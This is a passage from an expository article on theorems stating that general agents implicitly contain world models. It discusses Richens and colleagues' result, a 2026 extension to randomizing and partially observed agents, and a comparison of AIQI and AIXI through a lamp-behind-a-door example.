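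Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal for all goals of this kind while revealing nothing about the probabilities of outcomes, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomize, provided δ is below ½. At δ = ½, an agent could choose between the two goals by coin toss every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that simpler bets are enough for deterministic agents. In the lamp example, an optimal agent prefers "blue three times in a row" (probability 0.343) to "red once" (0.3), and "red once" to "blue four times in a row" (0.240). These two choices show that the probability of red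 is between about 0.275 and 0.318.

Cifuentes's extension to partially observed environments is harder to interpret. It holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states. The best policy for those goals acts mostly at random, and only its first move reflects what the agent knows. The agent may reach a goal without noticing. If the goals refer to observations instead, Cifuentes points out that an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. This is closer to AIXI's situation, since AIXI's rewards are part of what it perceives.

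The theorem does not show that good prediction leads to good action, because the model it recovers covers every action in every state, whereas AIXI's guarantee covers only the actions AIXI takes. Pursuing many goals capably therefore requires knowledge that on-policy prediction may never provide.

### Built-in and recoverable models

The word "model" has different senses in two claims that seem to contradict each other: Richens and colleagues' claim that there is no model-free path to general agents, and Kim and Lee's conclusion from AIQI. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (October 2026) remarks on how ambiguous the term has become, listing predictive models, video generators and learned simulators among its uses and adding that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model.

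AIQI is also general in a different sense from the agents in the theorem. It pursues one reward in many possible environments, while they pursue many goals in one environment. Suppose that the right door in the rich environment lights the red or blue lamp, and that the colour never affects the reward. AIQI can be optimal without learning how often the lamp is red, because it only has to predict its returns. An agent that may have to bet on the colour needs to learn that frequency.

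One could give AIQI such bets by showing it a goal in its observations and rewarding it for success. If it became good enough at them, its choices would reveal the lamp's probabilities, although none of its return-predictors forecasts the lamp itself. One could then recover a model of the lamp that was never built into AIQI. The existing theorems do not quite cover this case, because their goals have no deadline and AIQI discounts future rewards. Cifuentes warns that his result for partly observed environments might be false if delay is penalized.

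Being able to recover a model from an agent's policy also doesn't show how the agent reaches its decisions. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. They also distinguish success at new goals from success in changed environments, which requires the agent to know more. Suppose a lamp and a bell behind the door always go on together. An agent pursuing goals in that room needs only the probability that both go on. But to keep succeeding after someone cuts the lamp's wire, it has to know whether the lamp triggers the bell.

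AIXI is an example of the reverse combination. Its mixture is an explicit model that assigns a probability to every percept behind the right door, and its planner uses these probabilities at every step. But AIXI has only one goal, so an observer can't learn its probabilities by offering it bets. If it considers only the rich and the empty environment, has γ = 0.9 and always opens the left door, an observer can infer only that it assigns the rich environment a probability of at most 1/11.
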